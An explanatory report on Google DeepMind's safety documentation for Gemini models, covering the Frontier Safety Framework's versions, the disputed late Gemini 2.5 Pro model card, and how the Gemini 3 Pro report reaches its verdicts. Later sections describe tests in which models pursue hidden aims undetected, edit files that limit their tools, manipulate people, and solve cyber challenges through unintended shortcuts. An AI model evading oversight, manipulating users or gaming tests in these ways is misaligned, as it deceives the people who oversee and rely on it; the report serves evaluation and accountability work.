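# Google DeepMind's safety reporting for Gemini: model cards and Frontier Safety Framework reports

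## Model cards, the Frontier Safety Framework and Google's promises to publish

Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, develops the Gemini family of AI models. When Google releases a new Gemini model, it usually publishes a model card, a short document on the model's design, uses, limits and safety test results. For some models it also publishes a much longer report on whether the model could enable severe harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Google writes these longer reports under its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), the company's own rules for finding and reducing severe risks from its most capable models.

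Gemini 4 Argon is a recent example. On 13 October 2026, Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that the model was available to developers, companies, scientists and consumers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published the same day, presented Google's approach to the model's safety and security. The model card is also dated 13 October, and the long report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026), is dated October 2026.

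### Three kinds of document

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page has an entry for nearly every Gemini model since the first, including small and specialised ones for images or audio. Google calls the cards "simple, structured overviews" and revises them after publication. The page gives only the date of each card's latest version, so it may not show whether a card came out on time. For example, it lists Gemini 2.5 Pro's card under 27 June 2025, but the first version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), is dated 16 April.

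In 2025, Google planned to publish one technical report for each family of models. In the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind compares these reports to academic papers and says they describe the models' capabilities, limitations and benchmark scores. Google scheduled the Gemini 2.5 report for after "general availability", its term for the full release that follows a public preview, so people could use the preview well before the report came out. Google DeepMind published the report in June 2025, and it also covered two Gemini 2.0 models.

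Each FSF report covers severe risks from one model. Google promised such reports in the *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025), saying it would publish separate reports on dangerous capability tests "at regular cadences", but it didn't give the interval. The reports are long. The Argon report has about ten pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks alone, and its cybersecurity section starts after page 30. On its web page about the framework, Google DeepMind refers readers to the safety reports for full results and to the model cards for a summary, which gives the verdict but little of the evidence.

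### How the framework reaches a verdict

*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described three steps: identifying capabilities that could lead to severe harm, testing models for them, and applying protections when a model gets close to having them. Under the current version of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1 (2026), Google DeepMind does this in four risk domains. Three concern misuse by people: CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation, meaning large-scale changes to people's beliefs and behaviour. The fourth combines machine learning research and development (ML R&D) with misalignment, and covers models that speed up AI development or undermine human control.

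In each domain, Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimum capabilities a model would need to play a role in them. It uses these to define Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the levels at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

For example, a model reaches the CCL for CBRN weapons, "CBRN uplift level 1", if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift, in a set of reference scenarios, to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is the extra help a model gives a person attempting harm, which Google measures here against a world without generative AI. A model that only repeats textbook material adds little on this measure, while one that helps an amateur past the step where most attempts fail could add a lot. The definition involves a good deal of judgment, because Google puts no number on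 "severe", and in its report on Gemini 3 Pro Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm in such scenarios "highly uncertain" for lack of historical data.

Nobody can directly measure expected harm at severe scale, so Google uses early warning evaluations, which are meant to show that a model is approaching a CCL before it reaches one. Testers give the model extra computing time and "scaffolding" (software that lets it use tools and work in steps), because outsiders will build such systems around it after release. Google also sets an alert threshold for each CCL, a test result indicating that a model may reach the CCL before the next assessment.

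The safety buffer is the gap between the alert threshold and the CCL, and a reassuring verdict depends heavily on it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model at the CCL would score 80 on some test, that scores rise by at most 15 points between rounds of testing, and that Google sets the alert threshold at 65. A model that scores 60 has not reached the CCL, and any successor that appears before the next round should score no more than 75. Google can therefore release improved versions in the meantime without repeating the full assessment.

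This works only if the test measures what the model can really do and progress stays within the assumed pace. A model that scores 60 but could have scored 78 has almost no buffer left. If scores jump by 30 points between two tests, a model goes from "no alert" to beyond the CCL. Google acknowledges the problem of pace and says it may test more often or move the thresholds if it decides the buffer is no longer adequate.

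When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google examines it more closely and makes a response plan, which usually consists of added protections. The model may not have reached the CCL itself. If Google concludes that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, it may instead update the threshold. That is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but outsiders need to know about the change to interpret the next "not reached" result.

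For ML R&D, Google may also rely on information about how much its own research is speeding up. It reasons that no outside group will put much more effort into AI research than Google does, so internal experience is a fair guide. Outsiders can check very little of that evidence.

### What changed between versions

Google has published four versions of the Frontier Safety Framework. The table gives the rules on testing and release. In it, "safety case" means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model's risk is acceptable in a given use.

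| Version | When Google tests | Condition for release once a model reaches a CCL |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (17 May 2024) | Aims for every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | Appropriate deployment mitigations |
| 2.0 (4 February 2025) | "Regularly", for its most powerful models | Approved safety case before general availability |
| 3.0 (22 September 2025) | For the first external deployment of a new frontier model; again after a material rise in capability | Approved safety case before external deployment |
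| 3.1 (17 April 2026) | Before the first external deployment, with an exception for low-risk releases; again if a material rise could undermine the earlier justification | Approved residual risk assessment, including a safety case, before external deployment |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) gave a numerical interval for testing models, based partly on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Google only aimed to meet this schedule and did not commit to it, but outsiders could at least ask whether the safety buffer was big enough to cover the interval between tests. Google has not given a fixed interval since.

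Version 2.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) was in force when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. In it, Google DeepMind wrote that "we intend to evaluate our most powerful frontier models regularly", and that it also intended to test any model that might show an exceptional jump in capability. It did not tie these tests to release dates. The framework required a safety case before general availability, but only for a model that had reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL). Google defined general availability as public deployment for production use without significant restrictions on users or uses, so a preview arguably falls outside the definition, even when a great many people can use it. Google also warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

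Version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) closed much of this gap. It tied risk assessment to a new frontier model's first external deployment, whatever the release was called. Later versions of the same model needed another assessment only if they had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. The safety case rule now covered external deployments in general, and Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google was extending it to large-scale internal use of models that reach the CCLs for ML R&D.

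Version 3.1 loosened the retesting rule slightly. Under version 3.0, Google was to retest a more capable model because the gain might undermine the argument that its risks were acceptable. Version 3.1 requires retesting only if the model has become materially more capable and Google believes the gain could materially undermine that argument. Google may also skip the full assessment for low-risk external releases, such as access for a small group of trusted testers, if an internal body finds that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached the capability level.

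The larger change in version 3.1 is the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), a level below the CCL at which risk is significant. There are two TCLs. The one for CBRN matches the CCL described above, except that the harm is "significant but not severe". The other, for "stealth and situational awareness", covers models that understand their own deployment and can get around basic oversight, to the point where Google cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 had almost the same definition but classed it as a CCL, which is nominally a higher level. As a TCL it does not require a safety case, but a model that reaches it now needs a risk review before external release or high-risk internal use. In version 3.0, Google called the level illustrative and set no criteria for accepting the risk.

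*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* is a review of that version by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, writing in a personal capacity. The reviewer considers it an improvement overall, mainly because TCLs start risk management earlier and because Google raised the recommended security for models that reach misuse CCLs. The reviewer criticises Google for still relying on its own judgment with limited external accountability. Google may consult outside experts "as needed", but does not commit to when, in what role or with what information. The reviewer also says the framework does not explain the difference between "significant" and "severe" CBRN harm, and is vague about which tests would determine whether a model has reached the stealth TCL.

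The reviewer is bluntest about the governance section, which is one paragraph long and leaves out who makes which decision, who can block a release and what happens when teams disagree. The reviewer describes the section as new, but version 2.0 had a more informative one. In it, Google named three internal councils that might approve response plans, and gave one of them, the AGI Safety Council, the job of periodically reviewing how the company implemented the framework. Version 3.1 contains no names, so the framework has become less transparent on this point since early 2025.

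None of the four versions of the Frontier Safety Framework requires Google to publish a model's test results. In version 1.0, Google said only that it was exploring policies for alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies". The disclosure clause has hardly changed since version 2.0. Under it, Google aims to share information with appropriate government authorities if a model reaches a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", and it may consider telling other organisations. This is the framework's only disclosure clause. It covers a situation that the other rules are meant to prevent, and it does not provide for informing the public. Google does publish model cards and FSF reports, but the framework would permit it to stop.

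### The public promises

Any duty to publish has to come from somewhere else. Fortune (2025) reported an accusation that Google broke its promises over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which drew on commitments Google had made to governments. The three relevant texts are all voluntary, and none sets a deadline for publishing a report on a particular model.

The White House commitments of July 2023 are the most specific about releases. Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, list Google among the seven companies that made them. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include:

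- the safety evaluations the company conducted
- significant limits in performance that affect appropriate use
- the model's effects on societal risks such as bias
- the results of adversarial testing of its fitness for deployment.

The one express exception allows companies to withhold dangerous capability evaluations to the extent that disclosing them publicly would be irresponsible. The text does not distinguish previews from full releases, and it is hard to argue that a preview open to everyone is not a public release.

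It is less clear which models the commitments cover. They apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples given of that frontier include GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. If "current" means July 2023, every leading model since then is covered. If it means the day of release, a company has to report only when its new model is more powerful than every model already on the market. The first reading seems more natural given the examples, but the wording permits either. The companies also intended the commitments to lapse once regulation covered substantially the same issues.

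The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, issued in October 2023, calls for transparency reports with "meaningful information for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems". The suggested contents are close to the White House list, with risks to human rights added, and developers should keep the reports up to date. The reporting clause has no exception for dangerous information, although developers are to follow the whole code in proportion to risk. The code is weak evidence of a promise by Google because it is guidance from governments to developers and names no company. A reporting scheme followed in February 2025, and the first responses from 19 companies were published that April, according to the Hiroshima AI Process' *Reporting Framework* page.

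Google is one of the sixteen companies in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), usually called the Seoul commitments. Their only deadline is for a safety framework, not a model card. Each company had to publish its framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Google had published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework four days before the Seoul announcement.

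The companies promised to assess risks before deploying a frontier model, without defining "deploying". They also affirmed a list of existing best practices, which includes telling the public about a model's capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses. In a separate paragraph, they promised to be transparent with the public about how they carry out the commitments, including the risk assessments. Only the assessment has a deadline. A company that tests and releases a model in March but reports in June has arguably complied with the wording, though for three months the public had no way to check that the testing took place.

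The exceptions are also wider than in the White House text. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and the company makes that judgment itself. It should still share the withheld detail with "trusted actors", including its home government, which the signatories define as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. For Google, that is the US government.

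## The late Gemini 2.5 Pro model card and the dispute over it

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a model card. It advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" and within days made it available to all users of the free version of Gemini. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune magazine that safety documentation was "forthcoming". A week later, Nolan and Kahn reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025) that Google had still published none and seemed to have gone back on its promises to the White House, the G7 and the Seoul summit.

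The first card is dated 16 April, and Google revised it several times. According to TIME, an update on 28 April added the first detailed results on dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind updated the card again on 9 May to cover a new version of the model. The technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), followed in June.

| Date in 2025 | What Google published | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
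| 16 April | First model card | 22 |
| 28 April | Card with the first dangerous capability results | 34 |
| 9 May | Card extended to the May version of the model | 45 |
| 17 June | Technical report on the model family | 84 |
| 27 June | Latest version of the card | 94 |

The April card for "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" covered the same model as the experimental release, although the name suggests a successor. Google DeepMind took the card's benchmark scores from the 25 March version, and in May it renamed that model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" to distinguish it from the new one.

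### What Google disclosed in each document

The April card had almost nothing on dangerous capabilities. Its safety scores came from automated tests of how often the model broke Google's content rules, such as those on hate speech. Compared with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, violations fell by 3.6% for text and 4.2% for images. These scores provide little evidence about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

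*Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) reports critics' complaint that Google had not mentioned its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), but this seems to be wrong. A third-party copy of the card, saved on 19 April, lists FSF evaluations in one bullet point among the kinds of testing Google DeepMind had done. The card gives no results from these evaluations and no verdict on any Critical Capability Level (CCL). It also repeats Google's promise of separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon".

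By 9 May, Google DeepMind had replaced that promise in the card with the results. The new section covered four risk domains, and Google concluded that the model had reached no CCL. For the May version, Google repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests. In the other domains it relied on the safety buffer, because the March version had stayed below the alert thresholds.

Google had also changed its automated content tests. For the same March model, the newer card reported a 0.8% fall in image violations, compared with 4.2% in the earlier one. Google warned that the new scores were not comparable with earlier ones, so readers could not use the two cards to track the model's safety.

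The June technical report repeated the overall verdict with newer test results, and for the first time described what outside testers had found.

### The June results

Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an alert threshold in one domain, cybersecurity. The threshold is for the CCL "Cyber Uplift Level 1", which a model reaches if its help can cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Google tested for this with 48 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden information. The hard challenges are at the level of an experienced professional. The table shows how many challenges the model solved.

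| Results for | Easy (of 8) | Medium (of 28) | Hard (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March version | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| May version | 5 | 13 | 4 |
| June technical report | 7 | 14 | 6 |

A challenge counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. In the June report, Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge and the older models only 10 to 30, so its lead may come partly from the extra tries. Google responded to the alert by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on protections. It thought a model might reach the CCL after further revisions "in the next few months". Google did not publish the alert threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far past it the model was.

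On CBRN weapons, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than any earlier Gemini model on every multiple-choice benchmark Google reported. Experts also questioned it about individual steps in making a weapon. Some of its answers were precise and potentially usable, but it did not "consistently or completely" get people through the hardest steps. Google left chemical weapons out of these expert assessments and relied on outside testers to evaluate that risk.

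The verdict on machine learning research is the hardest to follow. Google used RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take a skilled person several hours, but left out two of the seven tasks because they required internet access. In the May card, Google DeepMind wrote that the model averaged roughly 10–30% of expert performance and treated this low score as evidence that the model could not speed up research much. Yet the summary table in the same card gave a corrected average score of 0.73, on a scale where 1 is a good human-written solution. In June, Google reported that the model's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions.

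The verdict stayed the same because Google had set the alert threshold above human performance. It reasoned that AI systems would match people on short, self-contained tasks like these long before they could automate research. That is plausible, but within six weeks Google had gone from arguing that the model did badly on the test to arguing that doing well on it proves little. Google also had no dedicated test for the CCL on speeding up AI development. The result is given as "CCL not reached" in its summary table but as "Likely no" in the text.

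Google tested two abilities related to deceptive alignment, the risk that a model works against its overseers. In the stealth challenges, the model had to pursue a hidden aim without getting caught, for instance by cheating at a customer support job. In the situational awareness challenges, it had to understand and change its own setup, for instance by editing a file that limited its tools. It solved two of the five stealth challenges and two of the eleven situational awareness challenges. Google ran these tests only on the March version.

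The outside testers worked on the May version, not the one Google released in March or the final one. Google paid them but did not name them, and it let them choose their own methods and turn off the safety filters. One group found the model about as capable of scheming as other models it had tested, and too weak to cause catastrophic harm that way. Another had experts pose as people planning a chemical or biological attack, and judged the model's instructions too general to help. Those who tested its cyber skills found it markedly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

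### The researchers' objections

Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the April card "meager" and saw in it "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), the missing results suggested to him that Google either "hadn't finished its safety testing before releasing its most powerful model" or had adopted a policy of holding results back until all its users had the model. He also worried about Google's plan to publish a full report only "once per model family", because specialised versions of a model can behave very differently from the original.

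Google's documents don't settle whether Bankston was right about the testing. In its 2 April statement, quoted by Nolan and Kahn, Google said it had completed "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before release. The April card listed these separately from FSF evaluations, so the statement did not cover the tests for severe risks. The card did include FSF evaluations among activities "held prior to release", but by May Google DeepMind had removed the words "prior to release". It explained that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL.

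That explanation suggests that Google was relying at least partly on the safety buffer when it released the model. The buffer was sufficient, since the new model crossed one alert threshold and no CCL, but nobody outside Google could have checked this in March. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, pointed out that Google's last report on dangerous capability tests dated from June 2024 and covered a model announced that February, as Gülen recounts. Woodside wanted more frequent reports, including on models that Google had not yet released to the public. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, objected that such a sparse document, weeks after launch, made it impossible to verify Google's public commitments, and the April card alone was indeed not enough to verify them.

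Other companies' records were mixed. OpenAI had published its safety report on Deep Research, a tool it released in February 2025, 22 days late, the same delay as Google's first card. It published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's. But OpenAI showed that prompt reporting was feasible when it released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, the date of Google's card, and published a safety report on them by the next day. Google was far from the worst. When TIME compared the companies at the end of August, xAI had still published nothing on Grok 4, a model from July.

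### The parliamentarians' letter

On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. PauseAI wants a moratorium on frontier AI development. The letter repeated the demands PauseAI had made at a protest outside the company's London office on 30 June, described in its *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025). After the protest, PauseAI volunteers emailed their representatives to ask for signatures.

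News reports counted 60 UK parliamentarians among the signatories. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, with 14 from the House of Commons, 22 from the House of Lords, and 27 from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner on digital rights, are among the best known.

The signatories accused Google of breaching paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, in which companies promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. They asked Google to:

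- define deployment so that a publicly accessible model counts as deployed
- publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models
- state for each release which government agencies and other third parties tested the model, and when.

The letter was somewhat out of date. It criticized a "minimal" card without substantive detail on external evaluations, but did not mention the June report, which has about two pages on them. The letter was still right that Google had not named the testers.

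Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo checks "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", with Gemini 2.5 "no exception". UK AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The reply omitted the timing of these checks, but a spokesperson told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release on 25 March. The spokesperson also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as private testers. Google did not say how long after release the institute got access or what it found.

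So the British government's testers had no chance to warn of a problem before the public got the model. This did not necessarily breach the Seoul text, under which companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". That wording leaves the decision to the companies, and Google's home government is the American one. Nolan and Kahn had asked in April whether the US AI Safety Institute had tested the model, and Google did not answer.

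### Was the preview a deployment?

In April, Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, gave the fullest defence to TechCrunch on 3 April. She said Google had already run safety tests, but the model was an experimental release. Such releases were meant to put a model out in a limited way, gather feedback and improve it before the production launch, when Google would publish a card. Google also delivered the technical report it had promised for general availability.

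Some evidence suggests that Google did not rush every release. In its blog post *Gemini 2.5*, Google said it was "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations" for Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons for longer.

The March release was not limited. Google had given the model to hundreds of millions of free users, saying it wanted to get it into "more people's hands asap". The danger of misuse depends on who can use a model and what it can do, and an unfinished model may be riskier than a finished one. Google's framework gave previews more leeway, but that was the company's own rule. The parliamentarians were right on this point, because neither the White House promises nor the Seoul ones make an exception for experimental releases.

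Google has a stronger case on timing, because the companies' promises set no deadline. By 17 June it had published most of what the White House text requires. Critics who call the delay a breach have to assume the promises imply publication at release or soon after. Most people would probably understand them that way, since a report that arrives months later can't help anyone decide whether to use the model.

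Google also can't use the White House text to justify the sparse model card it published in April. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in scope even on the narrowest reading, because Google claimed that it beat every rival. The exception for dangerous information doesn't apply either, because Google evidently did not think the missing results were too dangerous to publish when it released them 12 days later.

The charge under paragraph VIII is the strongest. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that Google broke the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, but "explicitly violated" paragraph VIII by not stating whether governments were involved, even when reporters asked. It adds that no later report cleared this up, which is not quite accurate. In June, Google wrote that it engages outside groups, "including domain experts and a government body", to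 test models with significantly better performance. It did not name the body or say when the testing happens. The commitment does not require a company to name testers for each model, so the June statement might narrowly satisfy it. In April, though, Google had declined to answer a direct question about government involvement, which it had promised to explain, and it did not name the institute until August.

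Google published version 3.0 of its framework 24 days after the letter. The new version's rule on first external deployments partly met the first of the three demands. Google still did not set a timeline for publishing reports or promise to name outside testers.

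## How the Gemini 3 Pro report reaches its conclusions

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and this time published the safety documents with the model. The Stack, a technology news site, linked to the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) report in its release-day article. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives the conclusions in a one-page table. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) repeats the table and explains the reasoning across 25 pages.

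Google tested Gemini 3 Pro under version 3.0 of its framework, then two months old, and concluded that the model had not reached any Critical Capability Level (CCL). In each domain, experts decided what the test scores meant for the CCL, and Google compared their conclusions with outside testers' findings. Cybersecurity is the clearest example of this process because it is the only domain in which the model met the alert threshold.

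### Cybersecurity

Google wanted to know how much a model could cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack. It studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware and state espionage, and split each into seven phases, from researching the target to the attacker's final actions. One or two experts per attack estimated the cost of each phase. Google then estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate.

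Suppose an attack costs $1 million, of which $300,000 goes on writing malicious software. A model that automates half of that phase would save the attacker 15% of the total. Google does not give its real estimates in the report, so readers can't repeat the calculation for an actual attack.

Tests can't measure such savings directly, so Google tests four skills that attackers need: reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools and staying hidden. It worked with an outside company on 50 challenges, 12 of them hard. Each hard challenge covers one difficult task, such as writing code to exploit a known vulnerability. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, which put it over the alert threshold. It solved two of the 11 through unintended shortcuts, but Google counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them as intended.

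Google had expected the challenges to become too easy, so it had prepared 13 new ones that simulate whole attacks. These may require the model to find a weakness, exploit it, map the network and break in a second time. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google concluded that the model was still below the CCL.

As in the earlier tests, one success is enough to solve a challenge, so the scores depend on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has about an 18% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and a 78% chance in 75. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each challenge and the Gemini 2.0 models only 10 to 30, which exaggerates the progress since then. The number of attempts doesn't explain the jump from 6 to 11, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100. But Gemini 3 Pro had more steps per attempt and extra tools, including web search. Google acknowledges that the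 scores are not strictly comparable, and says it cares more about measuring the newest model accurately than about keeping the test constant. That is the right priority for a safety test, though it makes the trend hard to read.

The large number of attempts makes the result of 0 out of 13 more convincing. If Google allowed 75 attempts here too, a model that succeeded in 4% of its attempts at one of these challenges would have had a 95% chance of solving it at least once.

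The result is less convincing as evidence about the CCL, which concerns how much the model helps human attackers, because Google had the model work alone. A model that gets through three stages of an attack and fails at the fourth scores zero, yet it could save a skilled attacker a lot of work. Google says that even partial automation of the key skills could make attacks cheaper. It calls the results on the new challenges preliminary and doesn't report how far the model got. The outside testers found the model faster than people at some well-defined tasks, such as basic reverse engineering (working out how a program functions), but weaker on hard ones.

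Google kept its cyber protections in place, including filters on users' requests and training to refuse harmful ones. It gives no figures on how well these protections withstand "jailbreaks" (attempts to get around them), though the model card lists jailbreaks as one of the model's two main risks.

### Biological and other weapons

Google tested for CBRN weapons risk with multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and expert red-teaming, in which specialists act as attackers. Gemini 3 Pro beat all earlier Gemini models on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory biology, but showed no significant change on a virology troubleshooting test. Its open-ended answers were mostly accurate, but they added little to what was already on the web and lacked the detail an attacker would need.

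The red-teamers split each attack scenario into stages and compared the model's help at each stage with what a person could find online. They found that the model mostly saved time. The outside testers for chemical and biological risks agreed, and added that it sometimes hindered people with less technical training. Those who tested radiological and nuclear risks rated the model's potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four levels.

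Google also cited preliminary results from a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, but did not say what the results were. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, confirms that Panoplia later became Active Site, so *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trial. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Google, helped fund the trial.

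In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that mimic building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, while the other could also use models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including the Gemini 2.5 series, with the safety classifiers turned off. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

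AI may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis of all the tasks estimated the improvement at about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

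The trial somewhat supports Google's view that a model's knowledge doesn't easily turn into practical ability. It is weaker evidence about Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model that nobody in the trial used, and about the "medium resourced" attackers in the CCL, who may know more than novices. But Google could hardly have run such a trial on the new model before release. METR notes that companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and that four frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR suggests running separate trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are reliable.

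### The change in the weapons verdict

Google had been more worried about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which it released three months earlier, in August 2025. That model met the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, and Google DeepMind wrote in the model card that it could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL. The main evidence came from eight experts inside the company and seven outside it, who judged that the model gave "substantial uplift" over web searches in some parts of an attack. Google released it with an internal safety case and extra protections, including human review of suspicious requests.

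By November, Google had decided that Deep Think had not reached the CCL after all. It attributed the decision to "subsequent analysis", which it did not describe. Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the alert threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on some biology questions.

Google had changed the definition in between. Under version 2.0, a model reached the CCL if it significantly helped a "low-resourced actor" with scientific protocols, and so substantially increased that person's ability to cause a mass casualty event. Version 3.0 also covers people with medium resources, but requires that the help result in additional expected harm at severe scale. Expected harm depends on the model's knowledge and on how likely someone is to attempt an attack and succeed. A model might therefore teach an amateur a good deal but add little expected harm, if most amateurs would still fail at the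 lab work.

Google says it made the change because the old approach focused too much on "model capability in isolation", while the new one is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". When it introduced version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest controls. The laboratory trial makes the change easier to defend, since it suggests that question-and-answer tests overstate the danger from novices.

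Expected harm is much harder to observe than capability. Readers also can't tell whether Gemini 3 Pro is less helpful to an attacker than Deep Think or whether the threshold moved. Google could have settled this by judging both models under both definitions, but the report doesn't include that comparison. The new definitions also omit two numbers that outsiders could have used to dispute a verdict: a tenfold cut in the cost of cyber attacks and, as an example, a doubling of the speed of AI progress.

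In *Gemini 3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz asked the model about the decision, and it replied that the decision was "scientifically defensible but structurally risky". Mowshowitz broadly agreed. He worries that Google relies on the model's lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people normally pick up in a laboratory, and has no good plan for noticing when models acquire it. The change mattered less for this release than it might have, because Google kept its CBRN protections in place. It could matter more for later models, since a model that reaches the CCL needs a safety case before release.

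### Manipulation and AI research

To test manipulation, Google recruited 610 people online. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them of a position and allowed to use manipulation. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments. Google then measured how far participants' opinions had moved and whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

The chatbots changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google says the results were not near the alert thresholds. Google does not say how large a difference between the two models the study could have detected. In a separate test with simulated users, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative language more often than its predecessor, even when instructed only to help the user reach a decision. This result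 had little effect on the conclusion because the CCL concerns how well manipulation works, not how often a model attempts it.

To test Gemini 3 Pro's AI research ability, Google used the same five RE-Bench tasks as for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had 16 two-hour attempts at each task, and on most tasks only the best attempt counted. It roughly doubled the Gemini 2.5 models' scores on two tasks. Google says the overall score was still "substantially below" the alert threshold, but its table of results gives no number.

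In August, Google DeepMind reported an average score of 0.96 for Deep Think, where 1 matches a good human solution. If it scored the tests the same way in November, Gemini 3 Pro's score was probably close to 1 or above it. That is not low, yet Google DeepMind still argues that models are unlikely to speed up AI progress much "so long as performance on this benchmark remains low". Its better argument, in the Deep Think card, is that these tasks are simpler than the full range of real research work because they need little context or preparation.

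### Misalignment

Google treats misalignment as an exploratory area and sets no criteria for accepting the risk. Its tests come from *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They argue that a model with hidden aims could cause severe harm only if it had a basic understanding of its own situation and could evade oversight as well as the top 5% of people can. A developer can therefore rule out severe harm by showing that the model lacks at least one of these abilities.

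They count the argument as valid if the model passes fewer than nine of eleven situational awareness challenges or fewer than four of five stealth challenges, though they call the exact numbers "inevitably somewhat arbitrary". Gemini 3 Pro passed three of the eleven situational awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges Google ran. Google had also left out the fifth stealth challenge for Deep Think, because earlier models had solved it and Google assumed Deep Think would too. If Gemini 3 Pro is also assumed to solve it, its stealth score is two out of five, still well short of four.

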